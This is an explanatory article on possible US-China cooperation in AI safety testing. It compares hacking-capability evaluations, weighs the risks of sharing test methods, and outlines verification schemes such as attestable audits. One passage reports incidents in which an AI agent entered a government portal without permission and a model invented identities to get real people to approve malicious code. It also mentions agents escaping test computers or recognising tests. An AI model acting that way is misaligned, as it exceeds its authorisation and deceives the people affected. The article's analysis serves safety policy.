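| AI dialogue | Confirmed in September | Confirmed in September |
| Incident channel | Confirmed in September | Confirmed in September |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it | No known confirmation |
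| Minimum guardrails | Trump announced them, undefined | No known confirmation |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent announced it, in two versions | No known confirmation |

Trump opposes global rules but could still make an agreement with China. The September deal gives no power to an international body, and each government would apply any guardrails itself. A shared test guideline would be easier to reconcile with his position than a shared threshold, because it would not stop anyone from releasing a model. But Bessent has described only an exchange of practices, which commits neither side to using the other's test.

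### Two countries' tests of hacking ability

Hacking is a good hazard to compare because the American order covers it and researchers in both countries have published tests for it. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models on three sets of hacking tasks. One was Cybench, which the Network also used. Another was CVE-Bench, in which a model must attack working copies of web applications that contain serious flaws from CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

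In October 2025 researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory published PACEbench, which also uses flaws from the CVE catalogue. Its exercises become more realistic in stages. The model first attacks a single vulnerable machine, then has to find vulnerable machines among secure ones, then breaks into several in sequence, and finally attacks a target with a firewall. None of the seven models tested got past the defences. The result is more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

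| | CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation | Framework under Order 14409 | China's content standard | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Attack copies of flawed software; solve security exercises | Secret | Answer at least 1,000 questions | Attack flawed machines, alone and in networks |
| Threshold | None | Secret | 90% acceptable answers | Warning line and danger line |
| Use of the result | Advice to officials and buyers | Early government access to the model | Part of the assessment before public launch | Research |

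The thresholds in the last column come from a July 2025 report in which the laboratory set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk in seven areas. No model it tested crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks.

Researchers in the United States and China both put a model in an isolated copy of a computer system, give it tools, and see whether it can exploit a publicly known flaw. They could agree on a procedure for this without disclosing any new vulnerability. The tests with official consequences have much less in common. The US government keeps its hacking test secret, while the Chinese government mostly tests the content of answers, though its agencies may well have secret hacking tests too.

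### The case for exchanging methods

The best argument for cooperation is that a dangerous model can cause harm far from where its developer tested it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and modify them. In the interview about military AI, Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. If Chinese laboratories got better at finding a model's ability to aid cyberattacks before releasing it, Americans would benefit even if the Chinese government cared only about its own networks.

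AI accidents can also cross borders. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. Two months later it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities during a British security test and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* cites both cases as reasons for the public alarm before the September summit. If a Chinese agent did something similar in an American power company's network, officials would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack, and records in a format they already understood would help them.

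Earlier that month, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked the countries leading in AI to share information on emerging safety risks, Xinhua reported. The incident channel is a first step, but it operates after something has gone wrong. Shared testing methods might prevent some incidents.

### The case against

A government that reported its best model's score on a hacking test would show its rival how good a weapon it had. Sharing the test exercises would reveal which targets it worried about. Sharing its elicitation methods, the techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, could be worse because they would work just as well in an attack.

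China would also learn more than the United States from a full exchange of test results. China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their models, so CAISI can test those models without permission, while the strongest American models are closed. A government that is concerned about its rival's gains has a reason to refuse an exchange even if it would gain something itself.

The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to a memo described in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The dispute is largely about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers commonly distil their own models, but American companies' terms forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

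This is a good reason not to share access to models or large numbers of their transcripts, but a weaker reason not to share a test procedure, which does not have to include any of a model's answers.

Verification is harder. A government could report a low score because its model was weak, because its testers were bad at eliciting the model's abilities, or because they did not try. Inspectors can audit a laboratory that tests pesticides under the OECD's system, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other's inspectors examine its most advanced models.

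These objections apply to some kinds of exchange more than others. Methods for keeping an agent from escaping a test computer, or for detecting that it has recognised a test, seem worth sharing because they would help both countries avoid accidents and add little to either's ability to attack. The hardest hacking exercises and the best elicitation methods should probably stay secret.

### Tests that each side could run alone

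Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which sorts kinds of cooperation by risk. They ask whether a joint project would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They find that shared protocols, and research into how to verify what the other side has done, may be suitable for cooperation.

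Scientists from both countries have also proposed a limit. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of computing's Turing Award, agreed that no AI system should be able to on its own carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Because this limit describes an outcome rather than a test score, someone would still have to decide which exercises predict that outcome and how many a model must complete before governments worry.

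A protocol for separate testing could begin with a model that both countries can download. Each country's laboratory would run it on the same public exercises, with the same tools and number of attempts, and report the result in an agreed format. The laboratories would then trace and fix the cause of any difference in their scores, as the Network's members did with the maths test in 2024. After that, each country could test its own models at home.

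Each side could also repeat some of the other's tests, but only on models with published weights. If one laboratory had misreported a quarter of a large set of results, repeating five tests chosen at random would expose at least one false result about 76% of the time, and repeating ten would expose one about 94% of the time. These figures assume that a repeated test reliably reveals a false report, which would require the two laboratories to calibrate their methods first.

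Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose a technical remedy for that gap in *Attestable Audits*. The model and the test questions go into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its owner cannot read. The hardware then signs a statement recording which model was run, on which test, and the score it received. The developer does not see the questions, the tester does not see the weights, and an outsider can check the signature. The researchers built a working prototype with Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta.

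The signature would not prove that the developer had supplied its most capable model, or that the test had brought out the model's full ability. Both governments would also have to trust the maker of the secure hardware. The main suppliers are American, so China might suspect a backdoor, and the United States is restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Tests on a shared open model avoid that problem, and the two countries could start them with equipment they already have.
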